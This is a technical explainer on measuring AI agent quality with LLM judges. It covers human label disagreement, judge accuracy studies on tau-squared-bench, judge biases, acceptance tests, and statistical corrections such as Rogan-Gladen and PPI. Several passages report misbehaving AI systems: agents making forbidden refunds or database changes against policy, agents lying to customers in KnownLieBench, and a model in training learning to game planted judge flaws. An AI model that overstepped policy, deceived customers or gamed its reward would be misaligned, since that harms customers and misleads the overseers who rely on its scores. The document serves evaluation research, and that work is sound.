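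Those experiments used simulated human response sets. The researchers had only people's forced choices, so they varied the assumed share of people choosing the negative answer who would also have accepted the positive one. The results therefore show how misleading forced choices can be, but don't establish how misleading they usually are. When that share was below about 20 to 30%, one measure that compares the whole distribution of forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. Labelling only 100 items with both forced choices and response sets recovered most of the benefit of response sets.

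### Rewriting a criterion, splitting it or keeping the spread

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option that labellers must choose whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Without that definition, labellers could choose "maybe" for different reasons, such as finding both answers defensible or not having finished reading.

The shop should rewrite a criterion when labellers interpret it differently and someone has the authority to decide what it means. The shop owns its refund policy, so it can decide how to label replies such as "just sort it out". Because criteria drift, it may have to rewrite a criterion more than once, each time relabelling the old trials and checking agreement on new ones.

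If labellers disagree because a criterion combines two qualities, the shop should split the criterion. Suppose the criterion is "explains a refusal well". One labeller fails a kind message that never says which rule applies, and another passes it for its kindness. The shop can ask separately whether the message names the rule and whether the tone is acceptable. Labellers will probably agree more often on the first question. If they still often disagree on the second, the shop knows that the dispute is about tone.

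Labellers' disagreement about tone may be worth keeping, because customers also differ in what they find rude. If three labellers out of ten call a refusal too curt, the shop can record 30% instead of a pass by majority vote. The support manager still has to decide how many objections are too many. A shop that worries about complaints might flag any message that three in ten people find curt, while another might wait for five.

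## How well automated judges match human judgements

The refund shop can use reference labels to find out how often its LLM judge is right. Without them, the shop might trust a judge just because it gives the same verdict every time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that such consistency can be poor evidence that the judge is right.

### Four graders on the same trials

Im ran agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and graded all 2,160 trials in four ways:

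- The benchmark's own check compares the final database and the agent's actions with a gold answer, the correct result fixed in advance.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and returns pass or fail.
- A second judge uses the same model but also reads the written policy.
- A simple rule compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

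In one trial, a customer asks the agent to cancel a booking, and the agent does so even though the policy forbids it. The benchmark's check fails the trial because the database is wrong, and the rule fails it because the task called for no change. The judge passes it. The conversation is smooth and polite, and the customer gets what they asked for.

Im ran the judge twice on every transcript, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2% of trials, and a judge that passed every trial would have agreed on 53.4%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07. Nearly all the disagreements came from the judge passing trials that the benchmark failed. It passed 929 of those 1,007 trials, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

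### Comparison with human labels

The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the trials. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They saw the policy and the full transcript, but not the gold answers or any grader's verdict.

The two labellers reached a kappa of 0.686 on the first question and 0.477 on the third. On policy compliance, they first agreed on 65% of trials, then met to settle what compliance meant and labelled the trials again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but both labellers now passed more trials, which also raised the agreement expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.306. They resolved the remaining disagreements together.

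Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 trials. In 58.4% of trials, the judge without the policy agreed with the final human verdict on whether the agent handled the request correctly. Passing every trial would have scored 56.8%. Most of the judge's mistakes were false passes, which made up 39.9% of all trials, while false fails made up 1.8%. The agent handled the request incorrectly in about 43% of trials, and the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those.

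In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im wondered whether shortened transcripts had caused these errors, because the judge had received at most 600 characters of each tool result. With full transcripts, it passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

The simple rule caught all 11, but it was almost certain to, because it checks whether the task called for a change. Im counted a change as forbidden if the task didn't call for it and the labellers rejected the decision. A fairer test covers all 53 trials in which the labellers rejected the agent's decision about the database. The rule caught 24 of them, the benchmark's check caught 40, and GPT-4.1 mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on what it was shown. In most of the trials the rule missed, the agent should have made a change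 but got its content or timing wrong. A rule like this would catch the refund shop's agent refunding a kettle on day 45, but it wouldn't catch the agent refunding $46 instead of $64.

### What a stronger judge and the policy changed

Im also gave the 120 full transcripts to two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below covers the 55 trials that the labellers considered correct on all three questions:

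| Grader | Agreement on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
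| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 did no better than its smaller version. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy was clearly better, though it still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. Its agreement with the labellers was 2.9 points below the rule's, but the 95% interval extends from 14 points below to 8 points above, so either the model or the rule could be more accurate.

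When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good trials. Some of those 40 fails may have occurred because the judge, reading the whole policy, was stricter than the labellers, who had agreed to call a trial compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a misstep and corrected it. Cao and colleagues found many τ-bench trials that reached the right result but broke a rule on the way. We can't tell from the human labels how many of the 40 fails were of this kind.

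They also can't show which grader is best at judging policy compliance, the quality the refund shop cares about most. The four original graders matched the labellers on 59.5% to 67.2% of trials, fewer than the 68.8% they would have matched by always answering "compliant". Two people reading the same policy reached a kappa of only 0.306, so a low score for a judge reflects disagreement over the question as much as the judge's ability. Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a separate check on recorded events, but has not tested this.

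The study has other limits. The results for all 2,160 trials come from a small judge model, and the agents ran on two models from April 2025. All the judges came from one company and used the same basic prompt. Im both designed the study and labelled the trials, and the second labeller worked for the same employer. The study also had only 11 forbidden changes, so a judge that passes 24% of such changes would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching them all. Current models may well do better, but a team would have to test them to know.

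The rule also uses part of the benchmark's gold answer, which a live service wouldn't have. Im proposes that a company could specify, for each type of request, whether the agent should change anything. This is too simple for refunds, where the right action depends on the delivery date. The refund shop would need a script that uses the order to determine whether a refund is due.

### Evidence from other agents

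Im identifies AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) as the closest earlier study. It compared 12 LLM judges with expert labels for success, side effects and repetitive behaviour on 1,302 transcripts of agents using websites. It also found that the benchmarks' own rule-based checks reported too few successes. Similarly, the benchmark's check in Im's study wrongly failed 11.2% of trials and wrongly passed 7.0%. A team that replaces its judge with fixed rules may therefore get fewer false passes but more false fails. The web agents had no policy to follow, so AgentRewardBench can't show whether judges notice policy breaches.

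Later work suggests that automated judges often miss problems that occur before the final answer. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in transcripts whose final answer was correct. Advani's judges were also poor at telling failed trials from successful ones in τ²-bench conversations, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

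### Agreement depends on the question

Other 2026 studies found much closer agreement between judges and people, but they asked the judges different questions. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 842 tasks built from *skills*, which are written instructions for a kind of professional work. Two experts split the requirements into single items with explicit conditions for passing. On 941 of these items, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with human verdicts about 96% of the time. Its verdicts differed from the human ones about as often as they changed on a second run.

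In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) gave their judge *grading notes*, each of which states one thing the agent should have done, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For an agent built on GPT-5, the judge's agreement with the human rater (kappa) was 0.84 on airline tasks and 0.92 on everyday phone-assistant tasks. Across four agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Each figure is based on only 27 to 42 notes, and the researchers counted every case the human rater marked "ambiguous" as agreement, which inflates the agreement figures.

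Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, asked agents to work out what the parts of small neural networks do. Two LLM judges and two people rated three aspects of the work: the agent's account of the network's overall task, its descriptions of individual parts, and the soundness of the experiments it planned to test its ideas. The judges did well on the first two and poorly on the third:

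| What the judge decides | What it can compare the agent's work with | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent met one requirement of a skill | Explicit conditions for passing | 0.90–0.91 |
| Whether the agent did one thing it should have done | A note saying what that was | 0.60–0.94 |
| Whether the agent identified the network's task | A correct description of the task | 0.86 |
| Whether the agent described a part correctly | A correct description of the part | 0.75 |
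| Whether the agent's planned experiment was sound | The idea under test, but no model plan | 0.48 |

These kappas come from samples with different mixes of good and bad work, so small differences between them mean little. The large gap at the bottom of the table is harder to dismiss, because the same judges and people produced the last three rows.

The judges did best when they were given the right answer. Im's study and the one by Chong and colleagues both used GPT-4.1 to judge agents on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The model reached a kappa between 0.71 and 0.93 when it had notes on what the agent should have done. Without notes, it had to decide whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and it did little better than a judge that passes everything. The agents and samples differed between the studies, but much of the gap probably comes from the notes. Finding a cancellation in a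 transcript is easy, while deciding whether the policy allowed it means combining several rules with the facts of the booking.

Chong and colleagues' good results provide little evidence of how well their judge would catch forbidden refunds at the refund shop, because their notes covered events that must happen but not events that must not. The judge also reads only the transcript, so, as they acknowledge, it can't detect database changes that the transcript doesn't show.

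Judges also agreed with people more where people agreed with one another. In the study by Khan and colleagues, two people reached a kappa of 0.96 on the network's task and 0.80 on its parts, but only 0.46 on the soundness of a plan. A sound plan has to rule out rival explanations, and two careful readers can think of different ones. The judges' agreement with people on soundness, 0.48, was about as high as the agreement between the two people, so a better model might not have raised it. Khan and colleagues decided not to use the judges' soundness scores as an official measure.

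Deciding whether an agent stopped at the right time is a similar problem. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) used LLM judges to rate, among other things, whether agents exploring a codebase were justifiably confident when they stopped. There is no reference answer for how much exploration was enough, so a grader has to guess what the agent would have found if it had continued.

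The refund shop can use this when it writes instructions for its judge. Im's labellers disagreed on a question similar to "Did the agent comply with the refund policy?" The shop can instead ask, "Before the payment, did the agent state the item and the amount, and did the customer then agree?" Anyone can check the transcript for these events. If a script has already determined that the order qualifies for a $64 refund, the shop can give the judge that fact too.

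The judge also needs all the relevant evidence. Im tested a language model as a safeguard that approved or blocked changes before they happened. The model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail trial it rejected a legitimate request five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950. Someone who looked only at the verdicts might have blamed the model's reasoning and switched to a more expensive model.

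### Known biases

A bias is an error that tends to go in one direction, so running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't remove it. The main bias in Im's smaller judges was leniency. A judge's strictness can also change with the wording of its prompt, as Im notes, citing Chou's work on judges of code quality. So the shop can't assume that a judge it found lenient will still be lenient after someone edits its prompt.

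Researchers have documented other biases since 2023. Judges may prefer longer answers. The refund shop tested for this by doubling the length of the agent's messages. Judges may also favour one of two answers because of its position. The shop can detect this by running each comparison in both orders, or avoid it by having the judge grade one transcript at a time.

Judges may also prefer the output of their own model. Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge agents built on each of the two models. When judging whether the agents had identified the network's task, each judge scored the agent built on its own model 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did. Both judges still ranked the agents in the same order. On descriptions of individual parts, Gemini scored GPT-5.4's agent higher than GPT-5.4 did, so differences in general leniency can outweigh self-preference. The researchers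 used the lower of the two judges' scores for each item, which stops either judge alone from inflating a result but makes false fails more likely.

The results from Chong and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their GPT-4.1 judge had its two lowest kappas, 0.60 and 0.71, when it graded an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1. Self-preference could explain this, but so could the agent's success rate. The agent did most of what the notes asked, at least on the phone-assistant tasks, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when nearly every verdict is a pass. The shop could tell these explanations apart by counting the judge's false passes for agents built on different models.

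### An acceptance test for a judge

Before seeing the results, the shop should decide how accurate a judge must be, as with its other thresholds. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes one such procedure. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, tests whether customer-service agents lie when their employer would profit from it. A judge decides whether the agent made a false claim and must quote it. Software discards the verdict if the quotation doesn't appear in the transcript.

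Two people labelled 60 conversations and settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 of the conversations to develop the judge's instructions. The other 30 came from test conditions that they had not used in development, and the labellers saw them only after the instructions were final. To be accepted, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on each set, and people could reject no more than 15% of its accusations of lying on either set. Two of the five candidates passed:

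| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Accusations that people rejected, both sets | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

All five judges had a kappa above 0.70 on the held-out set, so the three rejected judges were rejected because of their results on the development set. Each set had only 30 conversations, so some of these results could be due to chance. If half the conversations in a set contain lies, a kappa of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 1. A larger held-out set would have made the decision more reliable.

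The DeepSeek judge shows why a limit on false accusations isn't enough. People rejected none of its accusations, yet it disagreed with them about 11% of the time, so its mistakes were all missed lies. The kappa requirement excluded this judge, but it wouldn't exclude every judge that misses too many lies.

Suppose the refund shop tests a judge on 200 held-out trials, of which 60 are bad. The judge fails 42 of the bad trials and passes the other 18, and it wrongly fails 2 of the 140 good ones. It agrees with the labels on 90% of trials, its kappa is 0.74, and only 2 of its 44 fails are wrong, so it would meet both of KnownLieBench's limits. But it would miss 30% of the bad trials, which is far too many if each one is a refund that the customer never confirmed.

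The shop should therefore limit the two kinds of error separately, as shares of the bad trials and of the good ones. These shares don't change just because the sample contains more bad trials, as kappa does. For the confirmation rule, the shop might accept a judge that passes at most 5% of bad trials and fails at most 10% of good ones, because an unconfirmed refund costs more than a second look at a good conversation. Its test could then run as follows:

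1. Label trials for each criterion and split them into development and held-out sets, with all trials of one task in the same set.
2. Write down both limits.
3. Improve the judge's instructions using only the development set.
4. Fix the model version, the instructions and the evidence the judge receives, then grade the held-out set.
5. Accept the judge only if it meets both limits on both sets.

The number of bad trials matters more than the total number of trials. To be 95% confident that a judge passes fewer than 5% of bad trials, the shop needs at least 59 bad trials in the held-out set, and the judge has to catch every one. Few teams will have that many real failures of one kind. The shop can add edited transcripts like those it used earlier, but it should report results for real and edited failures separately, since the edited ones may be easier to spot.

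If the judge fails, the shop can revise the instructions and try again, but it needs new held-out labels each time. Otherwise it will gradually fit the instructions to the old labels.

A new judge model needs a new test, even if it's stronger than the old one. Li, Zhou and colleagues graded the same runs with GPT-5.5 and with Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement for the finished work on 52% of tasks according to GPT-5.5, but on only 30% according to Sonnet 5.5, although the three agents ranked in the same order under both judges. Human graders put the figure at 54%, so Sonnet 5.5 was probably too strict.

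Two judges that pass the same test can still give different results. When KnownLieBench regraded stored conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimates of how often agents lied differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 6.8 points, and by 16 points in one case. Part of the difference arose because the software counted Haiku's replies as "no lie" when it couldn't read their format. The refund shop should count unreadable verdicts separately instead of treating them as passes. With every judge, the estimated rate of lying was still higher when agents were told to lie than when they only had an incentive to.

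## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge that passes its acceptance test still makes mistakes, which affect the agent's score. If the refund shop knows how often its judge fails good trials and passes bad ones, it can use the judge's pass rate to estimate the true pass rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that correction to LLM judges. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, *q*₁, which is the share of good trials it passes, and its *specificity*, *q*₀, which is the share of bad trials it fails.

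Let θ be the true share of good trials and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge passes *q*₁ of the good trials and wrongly passes 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good trials, fails 70% of bad ones, and passes 60% of all trials. The true share of good trials is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. To check this with 1,000 trials, the 500 good ones produce 450 passes and the 500 bad ones produce 150, for a total of 600, or 60%.

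This judge overrates agents that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%, below the refund shop's 98% threshold. The judge also understates differences between agents. A true improvement of 10 points raises the judge's pass rate by only 6 points.

### A judge that the correction cannot rescue

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes bad trials as often as good ones. When *J* is small, the correction magnifies every error in *p*.

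Im's small judge, which passed most of the failed τ²-bench trials, is an extreme case. Im didn't apply the correction, so what follows is a calculation from the study's figures. The judge's false passes (39.9%) and false fails (1.8%) are shares of all trials, not error rates. The agent handled the request correctly in 56.8% of trials, which gives:

- sensitivity = 1 − 0.018 / 0.568 ≈ 0.97
- specificity = 1 − 0.399 / 0.432 ≈ 0.08
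- *J* ≈ 0.045, before rounding the other two

This judge would pass about 92% of trials from an agent that got everything wrong and 97% from one that got everything right. It actually passed 94.9%. The correction divides by the difference between the first two rates, which is 0.045 before rounding, so it multiplies any error in the 94.9% by about 22. A pass rate of 95.9% would have moved the estimate from 57% to 79%. An error of one point is ordinary, since even with 2,160 independent trials, chance alone gives the pass rate a 95% interval of about 0.9 points either way.

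Anyone who mistook 39.9% and 1.8% for the judge's error rates would calculate a *J* of 0.58, which looks good, and conclude that the agent was right 94% of the time.

The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, whose false passes and false fails were 13.1% and 13.2% of trials, gives a *J* of about 0.46. A one-point error then moves the estimate by only about 2 points. Its raw pass rate would have been almost right because the two kinds of mistake happened to cancel, but they wouldn't cancel for a better agent. If 90% of that agent's trials were good, a judge with these error rates would pass only 72%.

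### Where the uncertainty comes from

Besides the usual sampling error in *p*, a corrected score contains errors from estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ on a limited number of labelled trials. If the judge grades *n* trials, and people label *m*₀ bad ones and *m*₁ good ones to measure its error rates, the standard error is approximately:

√( [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*² )

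If the judge that passes 60% of trials graded 1,000 of them, and people labelled 100 good and 100 bad trials, the corrected score would have a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the true rate of 50%. Grading more trials would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Even with unlimited judged trials, it would extend 9 points on each side.

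Lee and colleagues adjust this formula for small samples. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one incorrect one to each labelled group, and about two passes and two fails to the judged trials. Without this, a judge that made no mistakes on 20 labelled trials would count as perfect. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut it off at 0% and 100%. In simulations with the error rates and numbers of trials used here, their adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

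### Which trials to label

Labelling equal numbers of good and bad trials is often wasteful. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each to get rough error rates, then dividing the budget so that:

bad trials / good trials ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁))

For the judge that passes 60% of trials, the ratio is about 1.15, so 200 labels would cover 107 bad trials and 93 good ones. The refund shop's judge caught 42 of 60 bad trials and wrongly failed 2 of 140 good ones. If it passes 94% of new trials, the rule gives about 45 bad trials and 155 good ones. The split favors good trials because when nearly every trial is good, a small error in sensitivity affects nearly every trial. This split is best for correcting the score, but it has too few bad trials for the acceptance test, which needed at least 59 to decide whether to trust the judge.

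The shop can't know which trials are bad before labelling them, but it can find more bad ones by labelling extra transcripts that the judge failed. Unless it then weights the results to correct for the oversampling, the judge will seem to fail both good and bad trials more often than it does.

The shop could also ignore the judge, have people grade 200 randomly chosen trials, and report the share that pass. At a true pass rate of 50%, the interval around that share would extend 7 points either way, compared with 10 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad trials must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help, even with unlimited trials to grade. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only with agents whose true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.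 For an agent with a true pass rate of 98%, the judge must be about 98% accurate.

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, none of the seven judges tested met this condition. But GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of answers with human preferences.

### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels alone can win because the Rogan–Gladen correction uses labels only to measure the judge. It ignores how many of the labelled trials were good, although in a random sample that number is direct evidence about the agent. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts from this evidence and uses the judge to refine it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that most of the later comparisons favour:

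estimate = *H* + λ × (*J*ᵤ − *J*ₗ)

Here *H* is the share of labelled trials that people passed, and *J*ₗ is the share of the same trials that the judge passed. *J*ᵤ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled trials. (Neither is Youden's *J*.)

Suppose people pass 110 of 200 randomly chosen trials (55%), and the judge passes 126 of the same 200 (63%). On another 1,000 trials, which have no human labels, the judge passes 60%. So the labelled sample probably contains too many good trials, which would make 55% too high. PPI and PPI++ both correct it by subtracting a fraction λ of the 3-point difference between the judge's two pass rates. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, which gives 52%. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. With this judge λ is about 0.5, which gives 53.5%.

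If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, λ approaches 0 and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore describe PPI++ as "essentially never worse" than using only the labels, though their proof is for large samples.

### Which method wins

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the labelled trials are a random sample of the trials under study. They prove that, with enough data, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts without further assumptions. Ordinary PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is always the least precise of the three unless the judge is perfect. Their formulas give these 95% intervals for the earlier case, where the true rate is 50%, the judge grades 1,000 trials and people label another 200:

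| Method | Interval, either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.3 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 5.7 points |

The gap is wider with weaker judges and fewer labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treating 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide in total, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide and so ruled out almost nothing.

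Another method, maximum likelihood, finds the true rate and error rates that best explain all the verdicts. With plenty of data, it matches PPI++. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, improve it for small samples by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which they estimate from the labels. This adds a slight bias but makes the estimate vary less. The restricted method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the methods that treat all trials alike. A version that groups trials by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

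How much a judge helps PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a formula for the number of labels that would be equally informative without a judge. With *m* labelled trials out of *N* in total:

effective number of labels = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

In the 1,200-trial example, ρ² is 0.375, and 200 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 291 without it. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of labels a study needs by about ρ² × 100%. By that rule, Im's small judge would save about 1% of the labels and GPT-5.6 Sol about 22%, if we calculate ρ² from Im's figures.

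Like kappa, ρ² depends on the mix of good and bad trials. The refund shop's judge had a ρ² of 0.58 in its acceptance test, where 30% of the trials were bad. If its error rates stayed the same, ρ² would fall to 0.34 for an agent that is right 98% of the time. The shop should therefore plan its labelling around the agent it expects to test.

The labels for PPI must also come from a held-out set. Arawjo recommends labeling 30 or more randomly chosen trials for each version of an agent, and no fewer than 15. For an agent that is right 98% of the time, 30 labeled trials will often include no bad ones, so the refund shop needs far more.

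*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual intervals become unreliable when there are few labels, and that an interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If the shop kept labelling until the interval cleared its threshold, it would approve too many agents. If the shop runs each task several times, it should also base the interval on task averages, as it would without a judge.

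### When the agent changes

Labelling every new version costs money, so a team may want to reuse the error rates it measured on the old one. Whether this works depends on what has changed.

If the agent's success rate has changed but the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't, Rogan–Gladen still works, but PPI with the old labels does not. Suppose the old version was right 75% of the time, and the judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, also passed 75%. The ordinary PPI correction would be zero. If the new version is right only 50% of the time, the judge passes 60%, and the PPI estimate with the old labels is also 60%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, even though it is less precise.

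That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change with the agent. Suppose the refund shop's new version writes much shorter messages, and the judge wrongly fails more of its good trials:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good trials | 80% | 85% |
| Good trials that the judge passes | 95% | 85% |
| Bad trials that the judge fails | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate | 82% | 77% |
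| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 80% | **72%** |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 80% | **85%** |

The new version is 5 points better, but the shared correction makes it look 8 points worse. When two agents share error rates, *q*₀ cancels out of the comparison:

estimated difference = difference in the judge's pass rates / *J*

Since *J* is positive for any useful judge, correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates cannot reverse their ranking. If the judge scores the worse agent higher, the correction widens the gap between them.

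Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and two judges decided whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often. But the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' pass rates with error rates measured on Qwen widened the gap to 33.0 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the corrected gap was 21.8 points, again in Qwen's favor. The 95% intervals for both corrected gaps excluded zero.

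Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval with Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right, though it put Gemma 14 to 15 points ahead. When a judge is this poor on one of the models, its scores give any correction method little useful information.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the average reached a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters. In a standard test, the model scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed none (*p* = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. When the test was corrected with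 PPI, using the 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant.

### When to label afresh

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each agent and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share error rates across agents, but sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in *J* could have been due to chance. Shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

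A check precise enough to justify sharing needs most of the labels that sharing was supposed to save. With 100 labelled good trials from each version, the refund shop could probably detect the example's 10-point drop in sensitivity, but not a 3-point drop, which would still lower the new version's corrected score by about 4 points. Once the shop has labelled that many of the new version's trials, it might as well use them for PPI++, provided it chose them at random.

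The shop should therefore label a fresh random sample whenever a new model or new instructions could change how its agent behaves, and always before a launch decision. To compare two versions, it should label the same tasks for both.

If only the judge changes, the shop can run the new judge on already labelled transcripts instead of labelling new ones, as long as nobody used them to develop that judge's instructions. Between releases, when the agent and judge stay the same, the shop can reuse the old error rates with Rogan–Gladen to track changes in the success rate. But a change in the mix of requests can still alter the judge's error rates. If the judge often misreads orders with several items, it will make errors more often during the Christmas season, when more customers place such orders.

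## What happens when a team optimises its own metric

Once the refund shop trusts its metric, it will use the metric to improve the agent. A developer rewrites the agent's instructions, runs the suite and keeps the new version if it scores higher. A *prompt optimiser* is software that automates this by having a language model write each new version, and it can try hundreds overnight. Either way, the shop ends up with whatever behaviour the metric rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake.

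### How a rising score can mislead

The worry about optimisation rests on three claims:

1. The metric differs from the goal it stands for.
2. Some changes to the agent raise the metric without serving the goal.
3. A search for higher scores finds those changes when they are cheaper than real improvements.

A metric nearly always differs from the goal it is meant to measure. The shop wants its agent to follow the policy with every customer, but its metric records an imperfect judge's verdicts on a few hundred simulated conversations. A script that looks for refunds above $100 without approval comes much closer to the rule it checks, but it can still miss a refund split into two payments of $90.

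Changing the agent can exploit some of a metric's errors but not others. If a judge misread one transcript in twenty at random, no instruction to the agent could raise that rate. But the shop's judge missed more early payments when the agent apologised warmly, so telling a careless agent to apologise warmly would raise its score.

A search may or may not find such a flaw, depending on the flaw and the search. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting their own flaws. They trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that highly rated answers become more likely. An LLM judge rated each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers added a bonus to the rating if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain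 words or self-praise.

They tried four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rating without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two it never learned to, perhaps because its answers rarely contained the feature. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, and started later when the feature appeared mostly in bad answers. Apologies are common in good support conversations, so a model trained on the shop's score would probably learn to exploit them fairly soon.

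By this argument, the risk grows with the amount of searching. A developer who tries three versions and reads the transcripts may never come across the flaw.

### Goodhart's law

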